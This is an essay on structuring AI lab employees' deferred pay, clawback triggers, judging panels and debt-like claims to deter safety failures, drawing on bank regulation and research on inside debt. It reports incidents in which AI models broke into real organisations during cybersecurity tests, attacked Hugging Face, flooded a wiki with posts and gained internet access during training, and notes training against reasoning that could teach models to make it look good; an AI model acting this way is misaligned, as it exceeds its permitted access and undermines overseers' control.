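The evidence on discovery lags at AI labs is very thin, and most of it comes from a few incidents in 2026.

A victim that watches its own systems can notice a break-in quickly. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed roughly ten days after the attack that its models had done it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

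Other break-ins took months to find. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic identified these incidents on 24 July, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August, about seven months later.

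Working out what caused the incidents took even longer. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A lab that cancelled pay based on the July account might have penalised the people who set up the tests and overlooked any mistakes in training the models. This is a good reason for labs to freeze vesting during an investigation, as UK banks do.

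Lapses in safeguards and training can last longer than break-ins. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August risk report. A technical error also exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the system that scores it during training, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three Claude models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

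A theft of model weights could go undetected for years, since the thief would have good reason to keep quiet. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions could also go undetected that long. Both possibilities are guesses, because none of these cases involved a weight theft or a flaw of that kind.

The 2026 cases are too limited to show that AI failures surface within a year. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so any failure found in them by August 2026 could be at most about eighteen months old. The cases also come from only two companies, and Anthropic found its own partly because it looked for them.

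Releasing all deferred pay at once after four years seems a reasonable starting point for most covered staff. Four years would have been long enough for every dated incident above, and it costs much less than six. People who control access to the weights are the best candidates for a longer wait. A lab could improve on these guesses by recording the dates of the original decision, the discovery and the attribution for every serious incident, and using those records to set the period for future awards.

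## Defining a safety failure and deciding who judges it

Deferred pay deters carelessness only if the lab decides in advance what counts as a failure and who judges whether one has happened. Managers can use a vague definition against people they dislike, while a definition that is too narrow will rarely apply, which has been the problem with the American rule on restated accounts. UK banks have worked with broader definitions for years.

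### The triggers UK banks use

The Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook requires banks to reduce unvested pay in at least three situations:

- There is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error.
- The bank or the employee's business unit suffers a material failure of risk management.
- The bank or the unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance.

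Misbehaviour, material error and failures of risk management can also trigger clawback, but staff keep pay they have already received if the bank just has a bad year.

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on pay, a failure of risk management is grounds for cutting pay even if the bank loses no money. Labs should copy this trigger because it lets them act on a near miss. They should leave out the statement's trigger for a financial downturn. A lab that pauses a dangerous model may well have a bad year as a result, and this trigger would then cut the pay of the people who made the right decision.

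When someone makes a mistake, banks must also consider cutting the pay of anyone whose seniority makes them indirectly responsible, including the senior staff who set the firm's culture, and of control staff responsible for weak controls. The criteria can include whether a manager took adequate steps to manage risk in their team. Banks should write down each senior manager's main tasks, including any urgent ones the regulator has asked for, and take success or failure at them into account when setting bonuses. These rules require banks to consider a cut but don't oblige them to make one.

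When the Prudential Regulation Authority shortened deferral periods in 2025, it accepted that more problems might surface after four years, and relied partly on the freeze on vesting during an investigation to limit the harm. If a bank opens an investigation a week before an award is due to vest, it can still cancel the award when the investigation ends.

AI labs have no regulator to tell them what "material" means, so they need more specific wording. They could base their definition of a safety failure on a skipped safety step, concealment, a defined incident or a finding by an outside body.

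### Skipping a required step

> The company may cancel an employee's unvested awards if the employee started, approved or continued a training run, internal deployment or release when they knew, or should have known, that a step required by the safety framework in force at the time was incomplete and had not been waived in writing.

This is the easiest trigger to prove, because the lab needs only its own records and doesn't have to wait for harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives a good example of a suitable step. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A manager who gave staff access to a model without that review would clearly have skipped a step.

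Other commitments are not firm enough to tie pay to. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it describes full safety cases, meaning rigorous evidence-based arguments about risk, as an "aspirational north star", so it would be unfair to cancel someone's pay for failing to produce one.

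The award terms also have to name the document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's other framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

The leaders who write the framework are best placed to manipulate this trigger. They can remove a step shortly before they want to skip it, or grant themselves a waiver. At OpenAI, they may not need to do either, because the *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, so a release against the group's advice need not break any rule. For pay purposes, a lab could delay the effect of any weakening of the framework by 90 days and require someone outside the launch team to sign each waiver.

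Under this trigger, an evaluator who runs every required test without thinking about the results keeps their full pay, while one who replaces a useless test with a better one but forgets the paperwork can be penalised. Probably nobody would have lost pay over the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered real systems. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet, watching the logs live or reviewing them more thoroughly could have prevented the problem or exposed it sooner. It described these as precautions that it and its testing partner could have taken, and did not say that anyone had broken a rule by omitting them.

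### Concealment and false reports

> The company may cancel unvested awards and recover vested ones if the employee knowingly withheld, altered or misdescribed a material safety result, or pressed someone else to do so, when dealing with anyone entitled to know it.

"Knowingly" is the most important word in the clause. If the clause covered every statement that turned out to be wrong, it would penalise people who published early, and the next team would wait longer to publish. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation of the incidents, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote. It had published a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

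A weak argument isn't concealment either. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, but the report's writers may have believed what they wrote.

If the clause covers only employees who knew about a problem, they can escape it by not finding out. A manager who suspects a problem can decline to run a test that could confirm it, or ask colleagues not to put their worries in writing. The lab could extend the clause to anyone who deliberately avoided finding out, though that is hard to prove.

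A harder case came up in September 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The clause would not apply to staff who had reported the episode to their managers. It would apply to the managers only if they hid the episode from someone entitled to know about it, and it is unclear whether that includes the public.

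Eleven days later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which should make any future omission easier to judge. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

### A defined incident

> A defined incident occurs when a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, when model weights leave the company's control, or when a model causes death, serious injury or more than $10 million of damage. The company may cancel the unvested awards of any employee whose lack of reasonable care contributed to the incident.

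The wording above is deliberately wider than the definitions in California's frontier AI law, which a lab might prefer to borrow. That law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably fit neither category.

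The wider definition has the opposite problem, because labs find more incidents when they look harder. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found no other cases as severe. Under a simple count of incidents, a lab that had never searched would have had a clean record, and its staff would have kept all their pay.

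Careful testing can look bad for the same reason. OpenAI described how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not caught. Because the company had limited and monitored the model's internal use, it could notice the behaviour, pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards. A lab should want its staff to do this, but a crude incident trigger would penalise them for it.

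The lapse that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 is a more mixed case. A model under training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. The containment failure might justify a penalty for somebody, but the detection and the pause deserve credit, and the delay between them needs an explanation.

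Employees who grade the severity of incidents or decide how much to monitor can manipulate this trigger. An incident should therefore start an investigation but never cost anyone money by itself. In the Anthropic case, investigators would have to determine who was responsible for what. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved, and the misconfiguration came from a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about it. If anyone at Anthropic failed to take reasonable care, it was more likely a manager who had not arranged for someone to check the partner's work than the engineer who started the test. The bank rules on managers would raise this kind of question.

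### A finding by an outside body

> If a court, a regulator or an appointed outside assessor finds a material breach of the safety framework, the company must investigate who contributed to it and may cancel their unvested awards.

An outside finding is harder for executives to suppress, but a lab can still influence it by choosing the assessor and limiting its time and access. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the 2026 incidents initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension. But METR got wide-ranging access, Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with it, and the company said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary.

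OpenAI has gone further by letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An assessor whose findings can affect pay needs all three, because an employee who could lose a lot of pay will look for any sign of bias.

This trigger can also punish openness. If METR's criticism of the risk report had cost anyone their pay, Anthropic's staff would have had a reason to oppose the next review. Compulsory audits would help, because labs could not avoid them by being secretive. Illinois has passed a bill requiring an annual outside audit and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety failure, according to CPO Magazine.

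Some outside findings concern only the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so the incident is weak evidence about whether anyone at Anthropic was careless.

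A lab probably needs all four triggers, but they should have different effects. Proof of a skipped step or of concealment can justify a penalty directly, because both are things a person did. Incidents and outside findings should lead to an investigation, and the lab should cancel an employee's pay only if the investigation finds that employee at fault.

### How Wells Fargo's board judged its executives

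The American bank Wells Fargo is a warning about relying on the board to apply these definitions, even though the board is the obvious choice. For years the bank set steep sales targets for its branch staff, and executives wanted each household to hold eight of its products. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

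An internal memo warned in 2004 of a sharp rise in cheating on the targets, and the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in branches in December 2013. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, most of them junior. Its board did not cancel any top executives' stock over the scandal until 27 September 2016, nearly three weeks after the authorities announced $185 million in penalties and a week after a hostile Senate hearing.

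| | Unvested stock cancelled in September 2016 | Further action in April 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | $41 million | $28 million of stock pay already received | $69 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the branch business | $19 million | $47 million of stock options | $66 million |

Penalties for other executives brought the total to more than $180 million, one of the largest recoveries of pay at any company. Of the $135 million that Stumpf and Tolstedt lost, only $28 million had already been paid out. The rest was stock or options that the bank could cancel. Tolstedt had agreed not to exercise her options while the directors investigated, so the bank could still cancel them the following April. Her agreement worked much like the UK freeze on vesting.

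The board was slow partly because it depended on the executives for information. According to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), management told the board in 2015 that about 230 employees had lost their jobs over sales practices. The directors learned the full number only from the settlement in September 2016. They had the power to act against top executives much earlier, but did so only after outsiders had made the facts public. An AI lab's board could easily be in the same position, since it also learns about most safety problems from the people who would lose money over them.

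### Choosing a judge

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Knows the work and can act within days | May have approved the decision in question |
| Board committee | Has authority over executives | Depends on management for information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees hold no shares | Would need its own investigators |
| Arbitrator | Has no stake in the launch | Slow, and may know little about AI |
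| Regulator | Can treat all labs alike | None currently judges lab employees' pay |

The chief executive is the worst person to judge serious cases. Staff would reasonably fear that the chief executive might investigate a critic but not a loyal colleague for the same conduct, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. An executive who wants to release a model also has little reason to penalise the subordinate who made the release possible.

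A board committee is better, but its members may have a conflict too. If a director owns $10 million of the lab's stock and a finding of serious failure would lower the share price by 5%, that finding would cost the director $500,000. The directors may also have supervised the decision under review. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees how the company manages risk at each stage of a model's life, so it could have to judge a release it had allowed.

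Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing any lab already has to a disinterested judge. Its trustees own no shares, which removes the $500,000 problem, and they have some authority because they can elect a majority of the company's board. But they would presumably struggle to hear dozens of technical cases a year. And if Mowshowitz has read the company's filing correctly, founders and employees together could overrule them, which would be most likely in a case against a popular founder.

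Even where regulators exist, they are poorly suited to judging individual cases. The UK's bank regulator sets the rules and can ask for records, but it leaves each pay decision to the bank. A similar body for AI could usefully check whether a lab ever applies its own triggers.

The most workable judge is probably a panel of three people with no equity in the lab, at least one of whom understands the technical work. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint them. At other labs, outside directors paid only in cash could. Managers would give evidence but have no vote. An arbitrator would hear appeals and any case against the chief executive or a director. The panel would need the right to question staff and read logs directly, or it would be as badly informed as Wells Fargo's directors were.

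### Proof, reply and appeal

The panel has to decide how sure it must be. Let *q* be the chance that the employee is at fault, *W* the harm done by wrongly penalising someone, and *M* the harm done by wrongly sparing them. A penalty does more good than harm on average if *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, which means

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If wrongly penalizing someone is as bad as wrongly clearing them, the panel should act when fault is more likely than not. If a wrongful penalty is three times as bad, the panel should be at least 75% sure. This supports different standards for different decisions. "More likely than not" seems right for cancelling unvested pay over carelessness. A finding of dishonesty can end a career, and clawback takes money the employee may have spent, so both call for clear and convincing evidence. Freezing an award does less harm and needs only reasonable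 grounds for suspicion.

A freeze can still harm the employee. If it lasts six months, the example employee has to wait for 3,000 units worth $300,000, and loses $60,000 if the share price falls 20% in the meantime. The lab should compensate the employee for such a loss if it clears them. A manager could also start an investigation just to put pressure on a critic, so the panel should have to confirm any freeze within two weeks and review it every three months. However, the panel shouldn't rush to a verdict, because early explanations can change, as Anthropic's explanation of its incidents did between July and September.

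UK banks must let employees under investigation state their case, and must tell them in writing how much pay they will lose and why. A lab should do the same for its employees, and should also show them the evidence and give them about a month to answer it. Nobody who took part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

The panel also needs a method for setting the amount. Banks consider fines, financial losses, harm to customers and damage to the firm's reputation, and can also account for how closely the employee was involved. They revise the amount if the full impact emerges later. A lab should put more weight on how careless the employee was and how dangerous the lapse could have been, since the actual damage from a near miss depends mostly on luck.

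Fair procedures cost money, but staff would want higher pay if they risked losing deferred pay unfairly. On the earlier assumptions, a 5% chance of such a loss would cost the lab an extra $2.8 million a year in pay for 200 covered staff. Whether a court would uphold the panel's decision is a separate question.

### Will penalties make people hide incidents?

The main objection to this approach is that people who can lose money over a mistake will hide it. Anthropic said it was handling its incidents in line with a "blameless postmortem culture", meaning that staff look for causes rather than culprits. Engineers value this practice because it gets people to talk openly about mistakes, and a lab could end that openness by cancelling the pay of the first person who admits one.

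Aviation has the same problem. American pilots who break a rule can report it to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another recent violation.

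In 2001, Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free of punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers had very likely noticed more than 15 problems a year before the change. The new duty to report must explain some of the rise, though, and the rise doesn't prove that flying became safer.

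Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units found that units with better-rated nurse managers had higher recorded rates of drug errors, probably because nurses there were less afraid to admit mistakes. The sample was very small, but in these units, cutting managers' pay according to recorded errors would have penalised the better-rated managers.

A lab can adopt the same kind of protection:

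> The company will not cancel or recover pay because of an honest mistake that the employee reports within 72 hours of noticing it. This protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or mistakes reported after the employee learns of an investigation.

Colleagues who made the same honest mistake should have this protection too, or they will pressure the person who wants to report it to stay quiet. A manager who receives a report and does nothing with it would fall under the concealment trigger.

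A modest reduction in the penalty, instead of a full waiver, would not persuade employees to admit failures. Suppose the example employee has $800,000 of deferred pay at risk. On the earlier assumptions about discovery, attribution and enforcement, someone who hides a failure has a 17.5% chance of losing the money, for an expected loss of $140,000. If the lab halved the penalty for those who confess, they would lose $400,000 for certain, so hardly anyone would confess for financial reasons alone.

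Reckless employees are the difficult group, because few people would want to let them off completely. The lab could take $80,000 from those who report promptly, which is less than the $140,000 they could expect to lose by keeping quiet. But if an employee could halve the chance of being caught by deleting a few logs, the expected loss from hiding would fall to $70,000, less than the loss from reporting. If better monitoring raised the chance of a penalty to 50%, the lab could take almost $400,000 from a reckless employee who confessed, and confessing would still cost less than hiding.

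## Debt-like pay that shares losses

A lab can use malus only if somebody shows that an employee was at fault. Inside debt, which economists have long studied, needs no such finding. Part of the employee's pay works like a loan to the employer. The firm owes the employee a fixed amount, and that claim loses value if the firm fails. This is meant to offset the incentive to take risks that comes with owning shares.

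### Why shareholders like risk

Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million, due in a year, and must choose between two projects. The steady project returns $100 million for certain. The gamble returns $180 million or $20 million with equal probability, so its average return is also $100 million.

| Holder | Steady project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
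| Shareholders | $20 million | $100 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Lenders | $80 million | $80 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Employee with 1% of the shares | $200,000 | $1 million | $0 | $500,000 |
| Employee with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt | $1 million | $1.8 million | $200,000 | $1 million |

Shareholders keep everything above $80 million, and their payoff can't fall below zero because they aren't personally liable for the company's debts. The gamble therefore more than doubles their average payoff, entirely at the lenders' expense. Economists call this risk-shifting. An employee paid only in shares also prefers the gamble, while one who also holds 1% of the debt earns the same average payoff from either project.

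Shareholders may even prefer a gamble that destroys value. If the two possible returns were $140 million and $10 million, the average return would drop to $75 million, but shareholders would get $30 million on average instead of $20 million. The employee with 1% of both the debt and the shares would lose $250,000 on average from this gamble.

### The theory of inside debt

Jensen and Meckling's classic paper *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976) compares the owner of a heavily indebted firm to someone playing poker with borrowed money and a very small stake of their own. In their model, shares work like an option to buy the firm back from its lenders by repaying the debt, and that option is worth more when the firm's value is more variable.

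Lenders who expect an owner to take excessive risks with borrowed money charge more for the loan, so the owner bears the cost of that expected risk-taking. The people an AI accident might harm can't protect themselves this way, because they never negotiate with the lab.

A colleague asked Jensen and Meckling why managers don't hold some of their firm's debt. They replied that a manager who held equal fractions of the debt and the shares would gain nothing by moving wealth from lenders to shareholders. A manager who held a larger fraction of the debt than of the shares would avoid risks worth taking. They could not fit the idea into their formal model and suspected that an ordinary salary already works somewhat like debt.

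Using a formal model, Edmans and Liu (2011) found in *Inside Debt* that paying managers partly in the firm's debt works better than paying them a bonus if it stays solvent, because the debt's value also depends on how much is left after a bankruptcy. In the example above, a solvency bonus pays nothing whether lenders recover $20 million or $70 million, so it gives a manager whose firm is certain to fail no reason to save the extra $50 million. Edmans and Liu also found that giving a manager equal fractions of the firm's debt and shares is usually inefficient. Most managers need a larger fraction of the shares to make them work hard, although a larger fraction of the debt can be better if bankruptcy is likely.

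After the 2008 crisis, other researchers adapted the idea to banks, where risk-shifting is worse. Banks get at least 90% of their funding from debt, compared with about 40% for the average company outside finance, according to *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2010). Depositors also have little reason to watch the bank, since the government insures their money.

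In *Reducing Incentives for Risk-Taking*, Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) proposed paying bank executives a percentage of the combined value of the bank's ordinary shares, preferred shares and bonds. They also suggested subtracting whatever the government had paid to support the bank or its depositors. This deduction is the closest precedent for charging AI lab staff for harm to outsiders.

In *Bonding Bankers*, Tung favored paying bankers partly in their bank's subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after it has repaid depositors. This debt trades publicly, so a risky strategy would lower its price, and the banker's wealth, long before any failure. Because the right mix of debt and shares differs between banks, Tung wanted regulators to encourage this form of pay by charging banks that use it less for deposit insurance.

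Bolton and colleagues replaced the bond with a market price for default risk. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and its yearly price, the spread, rises when the market thinks failure is more likely. Their formula is

pay = *w* + *a* × share price + *b* × (*B* − spread)

where *w* is salary, *B* is a high benchmark spread, and *a* and *b* set how much each price matters. Mehran (2011), in *Designing Executive Compensation to Curb Bank Risk Taking*, described a practical version in which the bank sets money aside for deferred bonuses, then cuts them if its spread rises above the average for banks and raises them if it falls below.

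But shareholders may not want such a contract. They can promise lenders a cautious chief executive, then rewrite the pay deal once they have the money. And if deposit insurance keeps a bank's borrowing cheap regardless of its risk, they gain little from caution. Bolton and colleagues concluded that regulators would have to intervene. An AI lab's board that adopted debt-like pay voluntarily would face similar pressure to undo it.

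### Evidence from pensions and deferred pay

Many chief executives already hold inside debt in the form of unfunded company pensions or deferred salary, which they can lose if the company goes bankrupt. Researchers largely overlooked this until the SEC required fuller disclosure in 2007. Some chief executives turned out to hold more debt than equity in their firms, according to Edmans and Liu's summary of their work, posted by Small (2010) on a Harvard forum.

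Sundaram and Yermack (2005) found that chief executives with a lot of inside debt ran their companies more conservatively. The later published version, which covered 237 of the Fortune 500 companies between 1996 and 2002, found that companies were further from default when their chief executives held more inside debt. But chief executives also moved from equity towards debt as they aged, so part of the pattern could reflect older people being more careful, or mature companies having both good pensions and steady businesses.

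In *Deferred compensation, risk, and company value*, Wei and Yermack used the 2007 disclosures to get around some of this. They report that when non-financial companies revealed large pensions or deferred pay for the chief executive, the companies' bonds rose in price, their shares fell and both became less volatile. The pay was already in place, so investors were reacting to the news of it. They evidently expected these chief executives to favour lenders over shareholders, as the theory predicts, but investors' expectations are weaker evidence than a change in how chief executives behave.

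Bolton and colleagues did a similar test on financial firms. Where the chief executive had more deferred pay than the median, the fall in the firm's credit default swap spread was 2.6% larger, after allowing for market movements. The effect is in the expected direction but small.

Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that US banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to equity in 2006 had lower default risk and performed better during the 2008 crisis. Van Bekkum (2016) also found less risk at banks with more inside debt. Kogut and Harnal (2011), in *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-taking in Financial Institutions?*, studied 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008 and concluded that pay in stock and options raised the probability of default, while cash bonuses lowered it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, by contrast, found no reliable effect from options or cash bonuses.

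These results mostly agree, but none comes from an experiment that gave inside debt to executives at some banks and not others. A cautious board may choose both a generous pension and a cautious chief executive. The evidence is probably strong enough to justify trying debt-like pay, but not to predict how much it would reduce risk.

A lab should fix the terms of deferred pay at the start and not let employees choose how to invest the money. *Inside debt and the design of corporate debt contracts* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong) points out that chief executives can invest some deferred pay in company stock or withdraw it before they retire. Either option makes the pay less like debt. *Abandon ship*, a study of US public companies, suggests that managers loosen the link between their deferred pay and company stock in bad times, and that those who do so then take more risk.

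### Bonuses that disappear when a bank fails

Switzerland's two largest banks tried something close to inside debt. In 2013 UBS began paying part of its deferred bonuses as contingent capital. It promised employees a fixed sum after five years, but would cancel the payment if its core capital fell below 7% of its risk-weighted assets (10% for top executives) or if the bank needed a rescue. Credit Suisse introduced similar awards the following year.

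In March 2023 Credit Suisse suffered a run, and the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it. The regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about $17 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses. Credit Suisse staff also lost their contingent-capital awards, which were worth roughly $400 million. UBS staff kept theirs because UBS had not failed.

The awards worked as written, but they are a discouraging precedent. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, twice the level at which the awards would have been written off. Its loss of about $5.5 billion on the investment firm Archegos in 2021 had not triggered a write-off either. Staff therefore lost none of their awards to bad risk management for nine years, then lost all of them at once. Shareholders received about $3 billion in UBS shares, even though they should lose their money before lenders do. In October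 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for writing off the bonds, and the regulator appealed.

William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had proposed a trigger that would apply much more often. In a 2014 speech he suggested that banks hold senior managers' and risk takers' deferred pay as debt for up to about a decade. If the bank then received a large fine, the deferred pay would cover much of it before shareholders paid anything. Dudley called this a performance bond and hoped it would encourage staff to watch one another and report problems early.

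For a lab, a fine is a better trigger for cutting deferred pay than bankruptcy, because a regulator can fine a company that is still making money. Suppose 200 staff each have $800,000 in deferred pay, for a pool of $160 million. If the pool covered a $100 million fine, each of them would lose $500,000. But California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so one violation would cost each person at most $5,000. The pool would also have the drawbacks of other group penalties.

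### Why a lab's own debt would not work

A lab can do a great deal of harm without missing a debt payment. If a model did $1 billion of damage to hospitals, a lab with $131 billion in cash could compensate every victim and still pay its lenders in full, so an employee who held the lab's bonds would lose almost nothing.

*Bankers' pay and excessive risk*, a Bank of England working paper, similarly concludes that when banks expect a government rescue, equity, deferral and debt-like pay don't correct risk-taking at taxpayers' expense, though they can settle conflicts between managers and investors. Malus and clawback can correct this risk-taking. An updated version adds that clawback works only alongside limits on options and similar pay, because shareholders could otherwise use such pay to cancel its effect.

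Paying lab staff in company debt might make them less willing to pause development. A long pause could make it harder for Anthropic to meet its commitments to buy computing power and repay lenders. An employee holding Anthropic's bonds would then have a financial reason to want the next model released.

Bebchuk and Spamann's idea of subtracting the cost to outsiders would avoid this, but a proportional charge would be tiny. In a lab worth $1 trillion, the example employee's $2.4 million of stock is 0.00024% of the company. The employee would therefore lose $2,400 if the lab did $1 billion in damage, but $480,000 if a delay cut the share price by 20%. Much of the $200 billion the lab would lose from that delay would probably move to rival labs, so the loss to the world would be far smaller and the employee's stock would give the delay too much weight. The lab therefore has to set the employee's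 loss from damage directly, rather than in proportion to their stock.

### A claim that shrinks after a safety event

Safety-contingent debt is a fixed claim that the lab writes down after a defined safety event instead of a bankruptcy. It could work as follows:

1. The lab puts a fixed sum for the employee into a trust that holds government bonds, so the claim depends on neither the share price nor the lab's solvency.
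2. The trust pays the employee after four years if no event has occurred.
3. If the judging panel confirms that a model the lab approved caused a safety event, the trust cancels a set percentage of the claim.
4. The cut applies to everyone who approved the model. Anyone who gave specific objections in writing beforehand is exempt.

The panel would not have to divide blame among individuals, which is often the hardest part of applying malus. The claim therefore suits the 20 or so people who jointly decide on training runs and releases, but not risk evaluators.

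Suppose the example employee joins that group and has the deciding vote on a release. Delaying the release would cut the share price by 20%. A safety event caused by the release would cut the price by only 5%, because outsiders would bear most of the harm, but the event would also cancel the whole claim. The table compares four packages worth $2.4 million.

| Package | Loss from a delay | Loss from a safety event | Chance of an event above which delay pays |
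|---|---|---|---|
| All stock | $480,000 | $120,000 | Delay never pays |
| Half stock, half claim | $240,000 | $1,260,000 | 19% |
| A quarter stock, the rest claim | $120,000 | $1,830,000 | 7% |
| All claim | $0 | $2,400,000 | 0% |

With stock alone, the employee does better by releasing the model even if a safety event is certain. With the claim alone, they would never want to release anything, which is the excessive caution that Jensen and Meckling expected from too much debt. The thresholds come from a small extension of the earlier formula for equity. If *s* is the fraction of the package in stock, *d* the fall in share price from a delay, *L* the fall from an event and *w* the fraction of the claim cancelled, release pays as long as the chance of an event is below

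*s* × *d* / (*s* × *L* + (1 − *s*) × *w*)

A lab can choose the mix of stock and debt-like pay based on the level of risk at which it wants the employee to hold a model back. If that level is a 1% chance of an event, stock can make up only about 5% of the package, because even a modest amount of stock outweighs a large debt-like claim when the event is unlikely.

The thresholds also hold only if the panel confirms every event in time. If the lab finds 70% of events before the claim pays out and enforces the penalty in half of those cases, the threshold for the half-and-half package rises from 19% to 50%. Shares that founders and long-serving executives already own also raise the threshold.

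A claim that disappears after one event would give the employee no reason to limit the damage or to be careful afterwards. Edmans and Liu's argument for debt over solvency bonuses therefore supports cutting the claim in steps. An event that staff contained within a day might cancel 25% of the claim, and one that they let spread might cancel all of it. The employee still can't lose more than the whole claim, however large the harm.

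### Capped returns

Starting in 2019, OpenAI instead capped how much investors and employees could earn from their stakes, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. According to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and later investors reportedly had lower caps. One stated aim was to encourage staff and investors to balance commercial success with safety.

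A cap that high has little effect. If it had applied to the example employee's grant, the employee would have lost nothing to it until the stock reached $240 million.

A lower cap helps in some circumstances. Suppose the grant were capped at $4.8 million, twice its original value. If the share price rose to $300, the uncapped stake would be worth $7.2 million. If a delay then cut the price by 20%, the stake would be worth $5.76 million, still above the cap, so the employee would lose nothing. At the original price of $100, a 20% fall would still cost the employee $480,000. The cap therefore removes the penalty for caution only after the company has done very well, and it never makes an accident more expensive for the employee.

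Weiss shows that a cap can also turn people against spending on safety. Take a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average. An owner whose stake is capped at $50 million can't gain anything but might lose $5 million, for an average loss of $2.5 million.

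Weiss's example doesn't include a risky launch, but by the same reasoning the capped owner would dislike one. A cap near the expected payout discourages gambles in general, so it helps safety only if the dangerous choice is also the financially risky one.

Investors were the more immediate problem for OpenAI. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on the company restructuring and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and says all its equity holders now own ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. A lab could still cap only employees' returns, but it would have to compete for staff with labs that don't.

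### Windfall equity

In the debate over paying risk evaluators in cash, someone suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely made the world much better. Unlike ordinary stock, it would pay nothing if the lab grew rich while the public suffered. If the payout depended on the world rather than the company, staff would also be paid when a rival succeeded safely, so they would have less reason to race.

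Windfall equity would require someone to decide, possibly decades from now, whether AI had made the world much better. An employee who discounts future money at 10% a year would value a guaranteed $2.4 million in 20 years at about $357,000 today, and less if the payment were uncertain. One employee has very little influence on how AI turns out for the world, so windfall equity would do more to remove a bad incentive than to create a good one.

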